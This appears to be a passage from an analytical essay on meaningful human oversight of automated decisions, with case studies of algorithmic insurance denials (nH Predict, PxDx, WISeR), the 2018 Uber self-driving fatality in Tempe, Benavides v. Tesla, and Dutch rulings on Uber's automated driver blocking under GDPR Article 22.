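UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide individually under Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict.

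According to the same memorandum, coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. This gives the tool influence over coverage even if no doctor ever looks at the prediction, because coverage is most likely to end at a review, and a patient with a short predicted stay may be reviewed sooner. One could test the two accounts by checking whether refusals cluster around the predicted discharge date more than patients' recovery explains, and how often medical directors extend coverage in the cases they receive.

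No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because the plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and how the company evaluated and disciplined its coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

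It also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the timing alone does not show how much of the increase the tool caused.

The surviving claims treat human review as something the customer bought. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid because they did not get the review process they were promised. In September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). An earlier timetable had the case ready for trial in December 2027. The separate lawsuit over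 PxDx is also at an early stage, and Cigna has until 23 December 2026 to oppose the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of a class of patients (U.S. District Court, *Minute Order*, 2026).

### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

California responded with the Physicians Make Decisions Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1120*, 2024). Senator Becker's office promoted the bill, explaining that AI should not have the final say on a patient's care. The act's name is slightly misleading, because California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care on medical grounds. PxDx could arguably have met that older rule, since a doctor signed every refusal.

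More usefully, the Act requires the clinician's decision to involve "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the individual circumstances. A doctor who signs a batch of unopened files does not meet this requirement. The Act also bars software from refusing, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds, and from basing its output solely on group data, though software may still approve requests.

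Several other states passed related laws in 2025, with important differences in wording. Nebraska's Legislative Bill 77 says an algorithm may not be the sole basis for a refusal, a requirement that a doctor might meet with a single click. Texas's Senate Bill 815 bars automated systems from making such decisions even in part. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, comes closest to addressing the problem at Cigna because it requires the medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

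California law sets a maximum time for a decision, normally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum. Guidance from the California Department of Insurance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), requires insurers to open their tools to inspection and periodically review the tools' performance. It does not require them to record whether a doctor opened the file, so an inspector would have to ask for the access logs to find out.

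Accountability is stronger, at least in law. California's regulators can fine a health plan for each failure, so the doctor who signed need not be the only one to face consequences. The plan must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. If only one in a hundred treating doctors had called the Cigna medical director with 121,000 refusals, that director would have had about 30 calls every working day.

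### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 Medicare began an experiment in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Doctors there must now ask for approval in advance for a list of procedures that Medicare considers overused, and private technology companies assess the requests with the help of AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a human clinician must review every refusal. The companies earn more when fewer requests lead to a paid claim.

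Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that in Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore overturned about 58% of the initial refusals (22 of every 38).

This is the best evidence in the American cases that a clinician can do more than sign off. But the evidence is early, and some doctors may have sent in missing documents in the meantime, so the new paperwork rather than the clinician's judgment may have changed some results. The figures also give little information about the 16 requests that still failed. Letters from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, show that it challenged four of the six contractors over problems such as backlogs and questionable patterns of refusals. Cohen (2026), in *New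 Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, found reports of harm to patients in about 1,000 pages of government records.

The pilot changed what doctors did as well as what Medicare paid for. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Untargeted services did not change significantly. Much of this decline may be good, since many of the procedures probably do little for most patients. But some of it may come from doctors who stopped requesting approval, and a clinician who reviews only refusals would not see those cases.

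### A human decision or a well-calibrated one

The other argument for a clinician is that patients are owed a human decision, whatever the error rates.

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, gives a reason to think so in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He starts from individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits rather than by generalising from other cases. An algorithm generalises by design, and even with more data, it only sorts people into finer groups. A human can notice a relevant fact that nobody thought to include and change the decision accordingly. Binns accepts that such discretion can conflict with consistency, which is also part of fairness.

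Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, disagrees in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He concludes that a general right of this kind cannot be justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, by the need for individual treatment, or by wider social effects. Human decision-makers also rely on generalisations, and their reasons can be as hard to inspect as a machine's. Huq would usually prefer an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, calibration means that if a tool gives a group of claims an 80% chance of being justified, about 80% of them are. Huq's right is also meant to deal with discrimination, privacy and due process.

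PxDx fails both standards. No one considered the individual patient, and nothing in the published documents suggests that Cigna checked its list against what happened to patients. The case gives some support to Huq's position, because patients would have gained more from a regulator testing the list than from the required signature, which did almost nothing for them and may have made the process look more careful than it was.

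Van Terheyden's case seems to give Binns's argument only limited support. His circumstances did not fit the list, but the decisive facts were already in his record, and he needed someone or something to consider it. A current language model could read the whole record in seconds and might well have approved the test. Binns's argument is stronger where the relevant fact is in no record, or where people disagree about whether it should count. For instance, a patient might be medically fit to leave a nursing facility but have nobody at home to help them.

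Under the American rules, software may approve coverage, but only a clinician may refuse it. This asymmetry seems sensible, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment. But it satisfies Binns only if the clinician considers the case, and Huq only if someone measures the errors.

### What the right to appeal is worth

Both sides can agree that people should be able to contest a refusal, but few people do. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing more than 49 million refusals in 2021, of which customers appealed about 0.2%. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. About 12% of those refusals were appealed, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

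It is tempting to conclude that 80% of all refusals were wrong, and reports on nH Predict have made this mistake. The "90% error rate" people often quote is the share of appealed refusals that the plaintiffs say were reversed. They also allege that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. If the appeal decisions are right, the share of refusals that were wrong lies between two limits:

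a·r ≤ share wrong ≤ a·r + (1 − a)

The lower limit is the error rate if every refusal without an appeal was correct, and the upper limit is the rate if every such refusal was wrong. For Medicare Advantage the limits are 9.6% and 97.6%. For the figures in the lawsuit they are 0.18% and 99.98%, so the error rate could be almost anything. The 0.2% appeal rate is itself doubtful for UnitedHealth's patients, since it is a sixtieth of the rate for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

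People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of Medicare Advantage denials that were wrong should be below 80%. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor supplies new information. Even so, the lower limit corresponds to about 307,000 denials overturned on appeal in one year.

Even a valuable right to appeal may not be worth using for an individual patient. Van Terheyden had the advantage of being a physician, yet he won only after an outside doctor reviewed his case, seven months after a $350 test. Someone who is ill or does not understand the letter may reasonably pay the bill instead. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, described the resulting incentive for insurers: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. If that held for the nerve test and every appeal succeeded,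 the company would pay about 890 of the 17,800 claims and keep the savings on the rest.

WISeR is meant to change that incentive by taking away a contractor's payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal. But as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, an appeal is possible only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim, or after Medicare refuses a claim in a review before payment. A clinic therefore has to treat the patient first and risk not being paid. If it doesn't, there is no appeal and the contractor keeps its payment.

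Rechecking a random sample of refusals, as could have been done to test the Polish profiles, would also cover refusals that nobody contested. With 400 cases, regulators could estimate an error rate of around 20% to within about four percentage points. They could then fine the insurer according to its estimated errors across all refusals, so that it would also pay for wrongly refusing people who never appeal.

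## The fatal test drive in Tempe and who answers for it

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat to oversee the car, had spent most of the six seconds before the crash looking down. She was the only person convicted over the death, although Uber had made most of the decisions that left Herzberg's life dependent on Vasquez's attention.

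The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with an experimental system that drove a fixed 11.2-mile loop using radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Vasquez had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. In Baum and Laux's terms, she was a switch, because the car kept driving unless she stepped in.

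### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object, and predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | It classifies her as a vehicle again, first standing still and then travelling along the next lane. The car comes out of a bend, about 243 feet from the point of impact |
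| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | It becomes a bicycle, first standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It becomes "other" again, now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It becomes a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around it is no longer possible, and the system holds back from braking for one second |
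| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gently, at 40.5 mph |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where Herzberg was going. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It then predicted her path from the typical behaviour of her new class: vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane, and unknown objects would stay where they were. The software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

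Uber's braking rules made things worse. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then waited for one second, without alerting the operator, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after the wait, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

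A rough calculation shows how much these rules cost. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the wait began, travelling at 19.3 m/s (43.2 mph). If a car brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*, its final speed *v* follows from its initial speed *v₀*:

v² = v₀² − 2ad

Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s, or 18 mph. But under the second limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing only the one-second wait would therefore have achieved little. The limits and the four seconds of wrong predictions mattered more.

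The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17, partly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, when the British test centre Thatcham Research re-created the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo avoided it or slowed down considerably. Uber later changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on, so the two systems could be made compatible.

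### Causes on three levels

Vasquez's personal phone streamed a television show throughout the drive. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no interaction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

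NTSB investigators named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. They listed further causes as contributing factors, and the causes within the oversight arrangement fall on three levels:

- The operator was looking at her phone, which Uber's rules prohibited.
- The company assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and did too little to keep them attentive. It had no safety division, and it rarely checked the video from the cameras it had pointed at its operators.
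- The state supervised testing too little. Arizona required no application or safety plan, and an order that its governor signed 17 days before the crash demanded a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside.

The last point is an example of nominal oversight built into regulation. Because a person was in the car, Uber did not even have to file paperwork, and the state did not check whether that person could do the job. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as a factor. She may have made that decision because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

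The agency's finding of "probable cause" does not assign fault, and federal law keeps the agency's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

### Why the monitor is least ready when needed

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, the 1983 paper that Baum and Laux cite, explains why Uber should have expected trouble. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, which usually include dealing with rare failures. But someone who only watches gets little practice and has a poorer picture of the situation, so they are least able to take over when needed. When Vasquez looked up, she had about one second to find the hazard, understand it and act.

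Bainbridge drew on experiments from the 1940s by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose subjects watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Later research found a related problem called automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because it usually works. It is closely related to the automation bias that can affect doctors. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed in 1993 that people busy with other tasks caught fewer of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. As the NTSB points out, this means that people tend to monitor a system less well the better it works. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the system driving.

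None of this fully excuses her. Mackworth's subjects were trying to pay attention, whereas Vasquez's phone began streaming the show before she left the depot. Her longest look down came only about 15 minutes into the drive on public roads. The agency describes her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of complacency. Both may be true, since after dozens of uneventful loops a person might well decide that a television show does no harm.

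Other operators seem to have made similar decisions. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. The real number was probably higher, since managers usually looked at the video only after someone had reported a possible violation. In the autumn of 2017, Uber stopped sending two people out in each car. It had introduced a tablet that made it easier to log events, and using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars. A second person could have seen Herzberg, and few people would watch television at the wheel with a colleague beside them.

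### The consequences for Vasquez and Uber

In March 2019 the Arizona prosecutor handling the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). The plea agreement allowed the offence to become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

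Uber faced some consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family, Arizona suspended its permission to test, and it closed its Tempe operation, laying off Vasquez. But the settlement did not require anyone to explain in open court why the car had one operator and no emergency braking.

### The verdict against Tesla

A Florida jury had the chance to divide responsibility in a similar case, Benavides v. Tesla. It concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but needs the driver's constant supervision. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed into a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon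 and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share of the award, according to The Express Tribune (2025). He had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

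The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers' attention better. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury agreed. The school's earlier post, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, describes a 2016 Tesla marketing film with the message that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla is in a poor position to blame drivers for not paying attention when its own marketing presented their oversight as a formality.

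Tesla's best argument is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, and so overriding the car's safety features, as well as failing to watch. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, makes this argument and adds that the missing features were not standard in 2019, and that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars brake for threats that don't exist. Uber had given a similar reason for its one-second wait. After dropping the wait, Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. The argument about industry standards is weaker for the other two features, because General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 that monitored the driver's eyes and limited hands-free driving to mapped highways.

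Tesla told the court that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026), but the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the federal court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, but the Arizona criminal court had only one defendant before it, so the two outcomes do not show that Tesla was more to blame than Uber. The civil trial did force explanations to be made public. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, thinks the fact that a jury saw Tesla's internal evidence matters more than the money.

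### Gap, crumple zone, or failure of control

Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what goes wrong in such cases. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know and control what it would do, but a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias argues that it would then be unfair to blame either of them, which leaves nobody to hold responsible.

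This fits only a small part of the Tempe crash. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would alternate between "vehicle" and "other" that night. But people at Uber had decided that reclassifying an object would erase its tracking history, that the car would wait before braking, and that one operator was enough. They also knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks, because Uber trained its operators to expect it. Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues that such gaps depend on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. Designers decide what a machine may do and managers decide when to release it, so we can hold them responsible for those decisions.

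The objection seems right about Tempe. It would be harder to apply to a car that had learned to brake from data, because there would be no written rule for anyone to defend, although somebody would still have decided to put the car on the road. Johnson's argument also shows only that people *can* be held responsible, not that they will be, especially when hundreds of employees each contribute a little.

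In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame wrongly falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technological system and its makers.

Vasquez's case resembles this pattern, but she had more control than the concept suggests. Under the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, she had causal power because the brake worked, and she could have known of the danger by looking at the road. She could not control how the car behaved in an emergency or whether a colleague sat next to her. It therefore seems fair that she had to answer for watching a show, but unfair that hers was the only conviction, since some of the blame she absorbed belonged to other people.

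*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, introduced the theory of tracking and tracing. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Everyone involved in the Uber test had an overriding reason not to hit a pedestrian, wherever she crossed. The car failed the condition because its software had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk and gave too much weight to avoiding unnecessary braking. Better software could have met the condition without any action by Vasquez.

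The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who understood what the system could do, could have influenced it, and recognised their own moral responsibility for its effects. Nobody at Uber fits this description well. The engineers understood the braking rules but relied on the operator always being alert. The head of operations, who also served as safety manager, had no experience in safety management. Vasquez had learned about the system's limits in training but had no say in its design.

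Of the three accounts, this one explains the crash best, because it covers the software and the organisation as well as the operator. But its requirement of "at least one person" is a weakness. A company might claim to meet it by training an operator thoroughly and having her sign a form accepting responsibility. She would understand her role better, but she would still be a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

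### Answerability in proportion to power

Accountability is meant to give those affected an explanation and to give people who could prevent the next death a reason to do so. Punishing someone who had no power over the outcome does neither. A stricter standard would therefore tie accountability to power, which depends on how much a person could have changed, how easily, and what they knew. The more power someone had, the more they should have to explain, and the heavier the consequences should be if the explanation is poor.

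A powerful company may have a good explanation, so its power alone does not put it at fault. Holding Uber responsible also does not excuse Vasquez, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. Even so, the consequences in Tempe were close to the reverse of what this standard recommends.

| | What they could have changed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Whether anyone was watching the road from one car that evening | Loss of her job, a criminal conviction and three years' probation |
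| Uber | Braking rules, Volvo's safety system, crew size and video checks across its test fleet | A settlement and the suspension of testing in Arizona, but no criminal charge |
| Arizona | Whether companies had to submit a safety plan before testing | Criticism from the NTSB; the state had not changed its rules by November 2019 |

Uber's later changes show how much power it had. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited each driver to four hours at the wheel per shift. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

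Pennsylvania came closer to the standard by questioning companies before anyone was hurt. Its 2018 guidance, influenced by the Tempe crash, asks them to explain how they will deal with tired or inattentive operators. For tests above 25 mph, it calls for a second person in the front or enhanced training for a single operator. Applying was voluntary, but the NTSB found that all six companies testing in the state had applied, and that Pennsylvania had asked each for more information before granting a permit.

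## Uber's automatic blocking of drivers and the legal test of human involvement

Uber uses software to monitor its ride-hailing drivers. According to the Dutch data protection authority, between 2018 and 2022 the software could block drivers, cutting off their income, without anyone reviewing the case. Where employees did review cases, an Amsterdam court saw little evidence that they had decided anything. Both disputes depend on how much a person must do before the law stops treating a decision as fully automated.

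### How drivers lost their accounts

Drivers get their work through Uber's app, so they earn nothing there while their account is blocked. The software tracked how they drove and how customers rated them. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the signs of fraud included taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Such signs are ambiguous, since a driver may take a detour to cheat the customer or because the police have closed a road.

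Uber and the regulators disagree about where humans came in.

| Reason for the block | Temporary block | Permanent block |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Automatic, according to the regulators | Uber says employees reviewed the case first |
| Low customer ratings | Automatic, according to the regulators | Sometimes automatic, according to the regulators; Uber denies this |

The Amsterdam court dealt with permanent blocks for suspected fraud. The Dutch fine of 2026 covers the rest of the table.

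### The ban in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. Software may still score drivers or flag suspicious trips, as long as a person makes any decision with serious consequences.

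The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and contains safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. The company must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences of those decisions.

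A decision may fall outside Article 22 if a person takes part before it is made, whereas a person who steps in afterwards is a safeguard for a decision that software was allowed to make. This gives companies a reason to claim that somebody took part beforehand, because the ban and its safeguards would then not apply.

According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"; Metikoš, 2023), a decision still counts as solely automated under guidelines that European privacy regulators revised in 2018 if the human intervention is only symbolic. The person intervening must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

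### The reviewers in Kraków

Uber permanently removed four drivers for alleged fraud, and they challenged the company in court in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Uber replied that its software, called ERAF, only detected possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that a specialised risk team in Kraków then investigated. Internal protocols required the team to look at facts beyond the software's signal, and Uber closed an account only if two members agreed. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

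On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a summary by a Serbian law firm, reports that Uber did not say how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers. The trade paper TaxiPoint reports that Uber also had not made clear how qualified the employees were. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were no examples or figures for cases in which a conversation with a driver had decided whether a block became permanent.

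The judges found that Uber had failed to prove its employees had considered the files, without establishing that they had ignored them. Placing the burden of proof on Uber was sensible because only Uber had the protocols, the logs and the staff. A driver in London could hardly prove what someone in Kraków had read. Similarly, the public learned how many seconds Cigna spent on each claim only because journalists obtained internal records.

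How well a requirement that two employees agree protects drivers depends on how independently the employees work and how often each notices errors. Suppose the software wrongly accuses a driver, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing. If they judge separately, the chance that at least one of them stops the removal is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. If the second reviewer copies the first, the chance stays at 50%. If both tend to trust the software, so that each notices only 5% of errors, even two independent reviewers would stop fewer than 10% of wrongful removals. Uber's protocols might have led to any of these results, and the company offered no figures to show which.

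The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed the driver in person before closing the account, and the court thought this made actual human intervention plausible. An interview is better evidence than a signature because it can bring out facts that the software doesn't have, such as the closed road. It is still imperfect evidence, since the employee may have already decided. Knowing how often drivers kept their accounts after an interview would give more certainty.

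### What the companies had to reveal

The appeal court ruled on the same day in two related cases, one about how Uber matched drivers with passengers and calculated fares, and one about its competitor Ola. Ola's drivers wanted to know, among other things, how its "fraud probability score" worked. Metikoš reports that the court granted most of the drivers' requests. The companies had to disclose the factors behind the automated decisions and the relative weight of each factor "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for the decisions.

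Both companies objected that this would expose trade secrets and help people evade fraud detection. The court considered a complete refusal disproportionate, because the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets. A driver accused of fraud mainly needs to know which trips looked fraudulent and why. Uber could reveal this without publishing the exact threshold at which a detour triggers an alert.

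Uber did not comply. In October 2023 the district court found that it owed two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case, Uber had supplied more information only about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed, and had disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

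The appeal court read the law as giving a right to an explanation only for *solely* automated decisions. If a human makes the final decision but relies heavily on a score, the affected person may have no right to learn how the score works. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers the broader view of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 ordered an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated. The criticism is convincing, because a driver whom an employee removes on the software's advice needs to understand that advice as much as a driver removed automatically. The AI Act of 2024 does add a right to an explanation for many high-risk uses, even when a human is involved in the decision.

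### The fine of €824,990,000

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French privacy regulator on behalf of Uber drivers. The case went to the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. The Dutch regulator announced a fine of €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, there were 171 complainants and the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

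The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22 by automatically deciding to block drivers, and Article 13 by not telling them enough about this. *Automated decisions* (2026), the account by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the question in the 2023 case of whether the reviewers' work was real did not arise in the same way. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations.

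Uber rejects the decision and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. According to Sterling, the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and it never automated permanent removals. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, pointing out that it removed 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The argument about brief suspensions is a serious one, since banks freeze cards within seconds when they suspect fraud, and few customers would want them to wait for an employee. But a driver blocked on Friday evening may lose the best-paid hours of the week, and an innocent one gets nothing in return. Whether a temporary block is acceptable should depend on how quickly someone competent reviews it and whether the company compensates the driver for lost income.

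The figure of 126 drivers is less persuasive, because it covers only one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), the authority has not published a total. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion, and the fine was 46% of that. The cap depends on turnover so that large companies notice the penalty. But under the GDPR, regulators must also consider the number of people affected, so Uber can reasonably ask a court to examine the amount.

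### Scores that other people act on

A lender's staff may make every loan decision, but software still determines the result if they refuse everyone with a poor score. The Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in SCHUFA (case C-634/21), its first judgment on Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and, in general terms, how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

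The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced. The ruling is useful for accountability because it places the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information.

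The Court did not define "strongly". The referring German court had told it that lenders refused loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. But a high rate of agreement is ambiguous, like the low override rate in Poland, because careful loan officers will often agree with a good score.

An experiment could separate influence from agreement. A bank could give its loan officers copies of the same files, some with a low score attached and some with a high one, and compare the refusals:

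influence of the score = refusal rate with a low score − refusal rate with a high score

If officers refuse 90% of files when shown a low score and 15% of the same files when shown a high score, the score changes the result in at least 75% of them. That would surely count as drawing strongly on the score. If the rates were 50% and 45%, the officers would mostly be responding to other things. No court has required such a test, and it would need files whose contents do not reveal the real score.

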